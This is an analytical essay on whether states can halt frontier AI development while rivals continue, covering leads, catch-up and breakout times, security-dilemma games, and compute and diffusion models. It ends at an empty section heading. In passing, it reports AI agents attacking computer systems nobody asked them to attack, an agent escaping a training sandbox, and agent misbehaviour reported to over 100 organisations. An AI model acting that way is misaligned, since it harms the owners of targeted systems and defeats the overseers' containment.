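# Whether states that halt frontier AI can hold back while rivals keep developing it

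## What a halt would stop, who would be outside it, and where things stand

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. In late 2026 these are large language models, programs that can write, code, do mathematics and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A halt is a government-enforced stop to making general AI more capable. Existing systems would stay in use, as would tool AI, which is confined to narrow or supervised tasks such as predicting the shape of a protein.

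Calls to halt or pause frontier AI go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Most people who argue for a halt today worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They think nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control.

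A government can stop only the developers within its reach. Halting states are those that have adopted a halt, alone or by agreement. Outsiders are states that have not joined, and they may keep developing frontier AI. An outsider that the halting states see as a competitor is also a rival. How long a halt could last depends a good deal on what outsiders do.

### How a frontier model gets its capability

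A developer starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

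The result of training depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the chips and running time available, often measured in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a network with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion fragments takes roughly 6 × 10^25 operations. Compute is the easiest of these inputs for a government to see, because chips sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power. Some proposals for a halt therefore set indefinite limits on how much computation may go into training any one network and on how fast the network may run.

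Algorithms are harder to restrict. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, which is what it means for algorithmic efficiency to rise. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate, for illustration), a developer who stayed under a fixed compute ceiling could, after three years, train a model that would have taken eight times the permitted compute at the start. An outsider whose stock of chips never grew would benefit in the same way.

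Data means text, code, problems with checkable answers, and the output of other models. Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. Distillation is one channel of diffusion, the flow of methods, models and know-how from the leading developer to followers. Other channels include published papers, engineers who change jobs, and open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. A halt cannot recall weights that are already public.

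### Three kinds of halt, and pacing

In a unilateral halt, one state stops and everyone else is outside it. If the United States halted alone, the most important outsider would be China, whose developers are the closest behind.

A coalition halt is one that several states join but at least one state capable of developing frontier AI does not. For example, the United States might stop together with Britain and other allies while China continued.

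In a mutual halt, the leading powers, currently the United States and China, stop together. The states outside it have far fewer chips, and each leading power has to worry mainly about the other cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for such a halt. One kind of halt can also be a step towards another. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause first and then bargain with China for a joint slowdown such as the group's "Plan A" (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Any halt might also include a resumption trigger, an event agreed in advance that frees the halting states to restart development.

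Pacing means developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. The best-known version is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He says explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them act as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, backs shared standards and independent auditors and likewise denies that pacing means an end to innovation, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

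Some advocates of a halt think this misses the point. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow the car to about 50, while Häggström would stop it. They disagree partly about whether anyone can learn where the danger lies while development continues, and Amodei thinks it is possible. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

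Any state that keeps improving its AI will eventually catch up with a leader that halts. It may or may not gain on a leader that only paces itself, because that leader is still advancing.

### Lead, catch-up time and breakout time

How far an outsider is behind a halting state is easy to confuse with how soon it would catch up. A state's lead is how many months ago it had the capability that its follower has now. If state A halts on 1 January, and on that day state B, an outsider, has a model about as good as A's best model of nine months earlier, A's lead is nine months.

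Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, and it need not be nine months. B might catch up in five months because it can read A's papers, distil from models that A still sells, and skip the experiments that failed for A. But if B has only a quarter of A's chips, it might need fifteen months.

Breakout time is how long a state needs, from the decision to go ahead, to reach a specified dangerous capability, so it depends on the capability. If the danger is AI that can do AI research without people, and B would need twelve more months to build it after reaching the point where A stopped, B's breakout time is seventeen months on the fast assumption and twenty-seven on the slow one. But if the danger is something A's existing models can already do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, B will break out by the time it catches up with A, and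 perhaps well before.

Response time is how long halting states need to detect a breakout, decide what to do, and make the response take effect. If A takes six months to notice B's effort, two to settle on a policy and eight to put it into effect, its response time is sixteen months. That is just short enough against a breakout time of seventeen months. This comparison does not directly use the nine-month lead, although people usually quote the lead.

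### Where things stood in early December 2026

No state had halted. The moves towards restraint had come mostly from companies, and all of them fell short of a halt.

Calls to slow AI down began in earnest in September. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. His plan would start with outside evaluators who had employee-like access inside each company, then move to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) notes that nearly 1,400 employees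 of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for the tools to pace automated AI development. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. The company called the pause "a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

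Anthropic followed with its own delay at the end of November, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He instead wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of development.

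Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The exact figure depends on one group's model of AI progress, but the effect is small because Anthropic held back a training run while continuing its research. A law that stopped only large pretraining runs would likewise let research continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable, which Lifland expects to have a larger effect. If maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, that wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation would delay it by about two months.

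OpenAI's leaders took a different approach. In November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits measured by perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory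 that broke the rules.

This differs considerably from what Altman and Brockman wrote with Sutskever in 2023. Their *Governance of superintelligence* said that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. By 2026 Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They still want to keep developing AI, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes building smarter AI as imperative.

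Among governments, Britain went furthest in asking for an agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails he wants in an international agreement: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check them, and AI serves the public good. None of these would require anyone to stop developing AI. Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" when it presides over the G20 in 2027.

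President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed regulating it. Reports differ on his wording. IANS, in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News, in *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". The first would seem to cover American law and the second only international rules, but in both versions he also rejects anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, as a halt certainly would. His government agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Days before the speech, it also moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust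 regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Leicht and Singer record that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering".

American companies lead. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would be between a ninth and a quarter of such a lead. Amodei gives this estimate while arguing that his company's delay is substantial, and a narrow lead makes that argument more convincing. But people who disagree with him about nearly everything else here also think the lead is short. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

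There are five views on whether a state can halt frontier AI while its rivals keep developing it. The first is that no state can hold back while rivals advance. The second is that a leading state can, but only for a limited time. The third is that a halt is safe only if those outside it cannot reach superintelligence first. The fourth is that restraint lasts if rivals also hold back and each can check that the others are doing so. The fifth is that resuming development would not protect a state that had halted. Supporters of these views disagree about how long a breakout would take, how far a developer with few chips could catch up, how much a state can learn about its rivals' progress, how useful the AI allowed under a halt would be, how domestic politics would affect a halt, and what the terms for leaving one should be.

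## The view that no state can hold back while rivals advance

On the first of the five views, if China keeps developing frontier AI, an American halt will either never begin or soon collapse, because a government that thinks it through will see that halting lets a rival become much stronger. The fullest recent statement of the premises is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic wrote it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but the premises support the case against a halt just as well.

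Frontier AI gives a state military, intelligence and economic power. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new capability in autonomous targeting, or in finding software flaws, within weeks. China's army already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April. The model finds vulnerabilities in software and chains them together without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That would have helped its spies as well as its army. The economic gains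 come from faster research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a state ahead in AI would pull ahead in those fields too.

A lead may also grow by itself. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute, so a developer with more compute finds more improvements and then gets more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as the best models help to build their successors. In an invented example, capabilities double every six months and state A is nine months ahead of state B, so A's models are about 2.8 times as capable as B's. A's models then become good enough to speed up research, and A's doubling time falls to three months. B's models reach the same point nine months later. By then A's are eight times as capable as B's, although A is still nine months ahead. If A had stopped when the speed-up began, B would have caught up after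 nine months, and nine months after that B's models would have been eight times as capable as A's.

A state that stops also cannot be sure of recovering. It would keep its chips and model weights, but its researchers would lose practice or leave for countries where they could continue their work, and it would have to guess what its rival had discovered in secret. The rival might also use its new power to keep others from catching up, for instance by breaking into the data centres of a state trying to restart. A government that sees even a modest chance of permanent subordination will probably not halt, and if it does, it will restart when the rival gets close. The rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason to use the pause to catch up instead of negotiating.

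The point about compounding partly weakens the point about recovery, though. If a lead compounds because of compute, a state that stopped with far more chips than its rival could restart with the bigger research effort, unless the rival had by then gained so much from better AI that chips mattered less. So the argument is more convincing against a Chinese halt than an American one.

### The security dilemma

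Both governments in this story may want only to be safe, rather than to dominate. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, they respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off. For example, a navy large enough to protect an island's trade can also blockade the island's neighbours. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the best-known analysis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

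Jervis used simple games to ask when states in this position would cooperate. In the version below, invented numbers show how good each outcome is for state A.

| | B halts | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 4 | 0 |
| A develops | 3 | 2 |

A does best if both states halt, which is worth 4 to it, so it is not an aggressor. It does worst if it halts alone, which is worth 0. Developing is worth 3 if B halts and 2 if B also develops. If A thinks B will halt with probability p, halting is worth 4p to A on average, and developing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Halting is therefore the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If halting alone would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, p must be above 12/13, so A would have to be about 92% sure that B will halt. And if A would rather win a race than share a halt, so that developing while B halts is worth 5 instead of 3, A will develop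 whatever it expects B to do.

Some people who say that no state can hold back seem to have that last case in mind, but their view doesn't depend on it. Two governments that would both prefer a mutual halt will still race if coming second is bad enough.

Jervis did not think the dilemma always ends in a race. It is mild where defence is easier than attack, and it can disappear where states can arm themselves with weapons that are plainly useful only for defence. It is worst where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of frontier AI are clearly hard to tell apart, because a general model that can find security flaws in a browser can be used to fix or exploit them. Whether frontier AI favours attack is less clear. The Firefox figures suggest that it can help defence a great deal, at least when the defender gets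 the model first.

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fits Jervis's account well. Along with a slowdown, Amodei wanted Washington to keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and make it harder for Chinese companies to use foreign data centres remotely. Amodei thinks these measures protect the lead that makes slowing down safe. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The legal scholar Peter Salib argues more generally in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

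### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Few prominent defenders of this view reject all restraint. Leavy (2026) comes close in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, siding with Trump against even a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, is more typical. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he rules out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. But he says of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should", and he favours independent auditors and transparency. He rejects a transnational regulator but expects Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another".

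It is hard to see why a slowdown would cost the country its edge if Congress ordered it but not if the companies chose it. Johnson may think that companies can reverse course faster than a legislature can. But companies that slowed down while their competitors did not would lose customers, so a voluntary slowdown would probably be small.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has moved further in his views on talking to China, or at least in his tone, though none of the statements cited here favours slowing down. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports his position in June. By mid-September the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls for pacing, citing the race with China, but Bessent said that it was open to talks with Beijing on "avoiding shared risks". *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and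 Caputo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States "remains the leader in AI". A few days later, in Manhattan, he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early October Bessent was still criticising "alarmism", but he conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026).

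Amodei has changed his position on slowing down. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. Anthropic's paper of May 2026 still focused on building a lead, but gave caution as one reason for wanting it. In a neck-and-neck race, it argued, companies on both sides would feel pressure to skip safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Four months later, Amodei proposed using some of the lead to slow down.

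In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises the September essay's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed by more. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects Chinese projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they get through those risks, he expects them to be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

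This rule allows only a short slowdown. Amodei estimated in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, but he hopes slowing down will provide an extra year or two. Using up a full twelve-month lead would provide only one year. The rest would have to come from a longer lead, which is why the export controls matter so much to his plan, or from an agreement with China.

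Amodei's reasons for calling a pause undesirable do not all depend on China. In November he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both would be reasons against a pause even if every rival had agreed to one. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe development was possible, "we would stop". That promise covers only one company, but it is in tension with the view that nobody can hold back, because China would be no less dangerous if Anthropic stopped.

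Even some who want a halt accept part of the argument. Lifland would pause AI research and development at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. But if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

### What a lead is worth

All of these positions assume that coming second would be very bad. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never shows how a better model would lead to military domination, and he asks what the advantage is in, how large it is and how long it would last.

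A country can be ahead in one area and behind in another. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, which a country can lack even if its models score well on benchmarks. Bauschard argues that a specific gap would matter, such as American systems being unable to detect, counter or recover from Chinese cyberattacks.

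Anthropic divides the AI competition into four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic transition. It ranks capability first because better models drive much of the rest, but it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. If so, having the best models does not guarantee an advantage, and a state that halted development but made good use of its existing models might lose less than Amodei fears.

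The size of the lead is harder to discuss because people measure it in months. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. At the invented growth rates used earlier, a 12-month lead means models four times as capable if capabilities double every six months, and sixteen times as capable if they double every three. We cannot tell from either figure whether the other side's defences would hold. Defenders of the view can reply that no government will want to test this, and they can cite a real case in which a new model, Mythos Preview, found flaws that people had missed for years. That case justifies a good deal of caution about falling behind in cyber capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival a year ahead could dominate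 a large military power.

Bauschard points out that a lead could be short, since an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Anthropic cautions that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest instead. This makes losing a lead sound less final, but it conflicts with the urgency of the rest of the paper, where Anthropic sees only a limited time to secure one. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven of the paper's assumptions, beginning with the idea that the next two years will decide the competition. It also notes that Amodei had published a version of the two-scenario argument in January 2025.

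An early warning can still be right, but the better reply to Bauschard is that a state has to keep renewing a lead that fades. Knowing about a software flaw, for example, is of little use to an attacker once the owner has patched it, so an advantage in cyberattack lasts only as long as the attacker keeps finding new flaws. A state that had halted AI development would have to look for them with old models while its rival used new ones.

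The economist Jason Furman argues that being first matters only in some areas. Medicine is plausibly one where it doesn't. A country whose hospitals get a diagnostic system a year after China's do loses a year of better diagnoses, but China is no more able to coerce it than before. Being first does matter in cyberattack, and in AI research if leads there compound. If most areas are like medicine, a government could accept being second in nearly everything. But frontier models are general, and the same model may improve diagnosis, find software flaws and design better training methods. So even if a halt would do less harm than it would if being first mattered everywhere, a state that stopped developing these models would still fall behind in the dangerous areas that frighten governments, along with the harmless ones.

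A large lead can also endanger the state that has it. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Anthropic believes nearly the opposite, that a close race is destabilising and that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. An American halt would ease Beijing's fear of being shut out for good. But as Chinese developers drew level, Washington would have the same reason to strike first that FP Analytics attributed to Beijing.

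## The view that a leading state can hold back for a limited time

If the United States stopped developing frontier AI, China would not overtake it at once. On the second view, the United States could therefore hold back for perhaps a year, spend that time on safety and security, and resume development before China caught up.

Whether a leading state can hold back for a limited time depends more on how long its rivals would take to catch up than on the size of its lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what the gap between the United States and China would look like if American companies slowed down. They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, espionage, smuggled chips and the use of American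 models. The larger the American part, the more China would slow down if the United States did.

### Nine times the compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that the United States can slow its AI development without unacceptable harm to its national security. He takes it for granted that slowing down is a good idea on safety grounds and examines only the effect on national security. He thinks the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, rather than a few months in research. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Dan Wang, in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026), estimates about seven times as much and puts the American lead in models at six to nine months.

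Nine to one overstates the advantage in research, because several American companies split the chips. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Its advantage in research speed is smaller, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks its research may be about 1.9 times as fast when the two laboratories have equally capable models. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so on this estimate a laboratory needs about four times the compute to double its research speed.

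Parrack would use some of that advantage. If the Chinese laboratory put all its compute into research, the American laboratory could match it with 29% of its own, leaving 71% for safety, security and customers. If the American laboratory instead used 57%, it would have twice as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory and its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and Parrack expects the American lead would then grow.

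He also doubts that pacing would slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that avoided such accidents might go as fast overall as one that sprinted, but one company's bad year is weak evidence that a slower pace would have prevented them. His point about security is stronger. If China can steal model weights or copy algorithmic secrets, it can erase much of the American lead overnight. American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state, and they need time to improve their security.

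Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives an earlier version of the compute argument. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, and that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to training costs. Under those laws, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large. This is a good argument for modest rules, but it has little bearing on a country that cuts its research by half.

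Parrack goes further, but he defends pacing rather than a halt. A laboratory with far more chips than its rivals can slow its research and still keep up, but it makes no progress if it stops research altogether. During a halt, the nine-to-one advantage would let the United States run more copies of the AI it already had and would help with a restart, but it wouldn't make China catch up any more slowly. Leicht (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, whereas a country that paces itself can change its speed as needed.

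### How the compute argument could fail

One of three objections Parrack considers to the compute argument is that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats concentrated compute, rather than national totals, as what matters. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project gives much the same reason for expecting five times the compute to produce a lead of only three to six months. It estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If the United States and China together own 90% of the world's AI compute (an invented figure) and split it nine to one, China has 9%. On those estimates, a project that pooled all of China's share would be about level with OpenAI and have more than half as much compute as Google. The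 3.5-fold edge would shrink a great deal or disappear.

Parrack's figures weaken this point a little. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and have seventeen times as much compute left as China. Pooling would also leave Chinese companies with fewer chips for their customers. CSIS thinks China might keep pace with training runs on several hundred thousand chips, but expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030 if current trends continue. Still, a large national total of compute speeds up American research only if the companies combine their efforts, and the US government would have to arrange that while telling them to slow down.

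Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, about ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed generous chip sales to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* warns that current controls do not protect this ratio. Even Nvidia's H200, which is well behind its best chips, has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C.

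Such sales could quickly shrink a nine-to-one advantage in chips. If the United States doubled its stock in a year and China added half as many chips as the United States did, the ratio would fall from nine to about 3.3. If the gap between individual laboratories shrank in proportion, the American laboratory would go from researching 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart to about 1.1 times. So a government that relied on Parrack's argument would need to settle its chip policy before slowing down, and then keep to it.

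The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. If it did, it would still have its chips and could return to full speed. If a Chinese laboratory were three months ahead and an American one researched 1.9 times as fast, the American laboratory would catch up in a little over three months, ignoring the help the Chinese laboratory would get from its better models. How much that help matters depends on when the accident happens, and explaining why requires a model of how AI speeds up research.

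### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built such a model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses it mainly to study agreements between rivals, but begins with a leader that halts alone. In the simplest version, the follower closes the gap in capability, G, in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. After the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks each month by

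a + δG.

To find out when it reaches zero, add a/δ to the gap. The sum, G + a/δ, shrinks at a constant percentage rate, δ, as a radioactive substance does. If the gap at the halt is G₀, the sum starts at G₀ + a/δ, and the follower has caught up when it has fallen to a/δ. It must therefore shrink by a factor of 1 + δG₀/a. Gan writes u for δG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Shrinking by a factor of 1 + u at the rate δ takes

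catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The lead follows from the same quantities. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at a + δG₀ a month, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

With no diffusion the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises as diffusion becomes more important.

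Gan's figures for the lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If a six-month lead takes twelve months to close, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 80% of the follower's progress at the halt, and δ is about 13% a month. If the gap at the halt is 100 units, the follower progresses as follows.

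| Months after the halt | Gap left | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower slows down as it runs out of things to copy, so after six months it still has almost a third of the gap left to close. At its original speed of almost 17 units a month, it would have closed the whole gap by then.

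In Gan's fuller version, research speeds up as models improve and as both countries add chips. When that version is fitted to the same lead and catch-up time, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, and δ is 10.6% a month. These numbers differ slightly from those in the table because the follower's own research accelerates as it catches up.

Gan derived the 81% by assuming that a six-month lead would last a year and calculating how much diffusion that would require. The model therefore explains how the AI Futures Project's estimate could be true, but gives no independent reason to believe it. The result also depends heavily on the size of the lead. If catching up takes a year, the simple version of the model needs diffusion to supply 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, but only 58% with an eight-month lead.

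The fuller version also assumes that compute doubles every six months in both countries, that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and that full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than as estimates of what either country can do.

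Copying the leader plausibly gets harder as the gap narrows, at least through published methods and distillation. But a spy who steals the leader's weights closes the whole gap at once. Smuggled chips, one of the American contributions that tilmanr and Schaeffer list, would also keep speeding up China's own research even as it drew level.

Parrack's estimate fits badly with Gan's. If an American laboratory's research is 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, the Chinese laboratory's research runs at about 53% of the American speed, compared with 13% in Gan's calibration. Gan also tries stronger followers, keeping the lead at six months. A follower at 42% of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months, and one at 71% catches up in 6.0 months. Parrack's 53% is between the two, so it implies a catch-up time of about seven months rather than twelve. Chinese laboratories may have handicaps besides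 compute, in which case 53% is too high. But anyone who uses both arguments to defend a year-long halt should explain the difference.

### How slowly a leader can go

A leader that slows down instead of stopping still adds to the gap, G. If it moves at a constant speed ν, the gap changes each month by ν − a − δG, where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δG is the speed the follower gains from diffusion. The gap tends towards (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader first reaches the last milestone that matters. The threshold is a, regardless of diffusion, because a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

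In the example above, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its original speed without ever losing first place. But at half speed, the gap would shrink from 100 units towards 37, and the longest the leader could later halt without losing first place would fall from twelve months to just under seven. So a government that slows down for a long time can't count on being able to halt for a year afterwards.

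This also qualifies Parrack's proposal to devote twice as much compute to research as China does. The American lead would grow if there were no diffusion, but with diffusion as strong as in the example, it would shrink to about a tenth of its original size, ignoring the extra help American researchers get from their better models. The proposal therefore depends on Parrack's other recommendation, to use the time to work on security. In Gan's fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

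In the same model, the leader puts half its compute into making its AI more capable when it runs at full speed, but it can cut that share to 0.86% and stay ahead. If it cuts the share to 0.5% and spends a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum share is so low because Gan's follower is so weak on its own. With Parrack's 53% in the same formula, the minimum rises to about 14%.

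In Gan's calibration, AI at the end of the 18 months does research ten times as fast as AI at the start, given the same compute. A laboratory whose compute makes it 1.9 times as fast as a rival would therefore lose that advantage if the rival were ahead by about 28% of the distance from start to end. At full speed, the first 28% takes nearly a year, and the last 28% takes a little over a month. So a country that accidentally fell a few months behind could probably recover early on, but near the end even a month or two might be too much.

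### What pacing measures would buy

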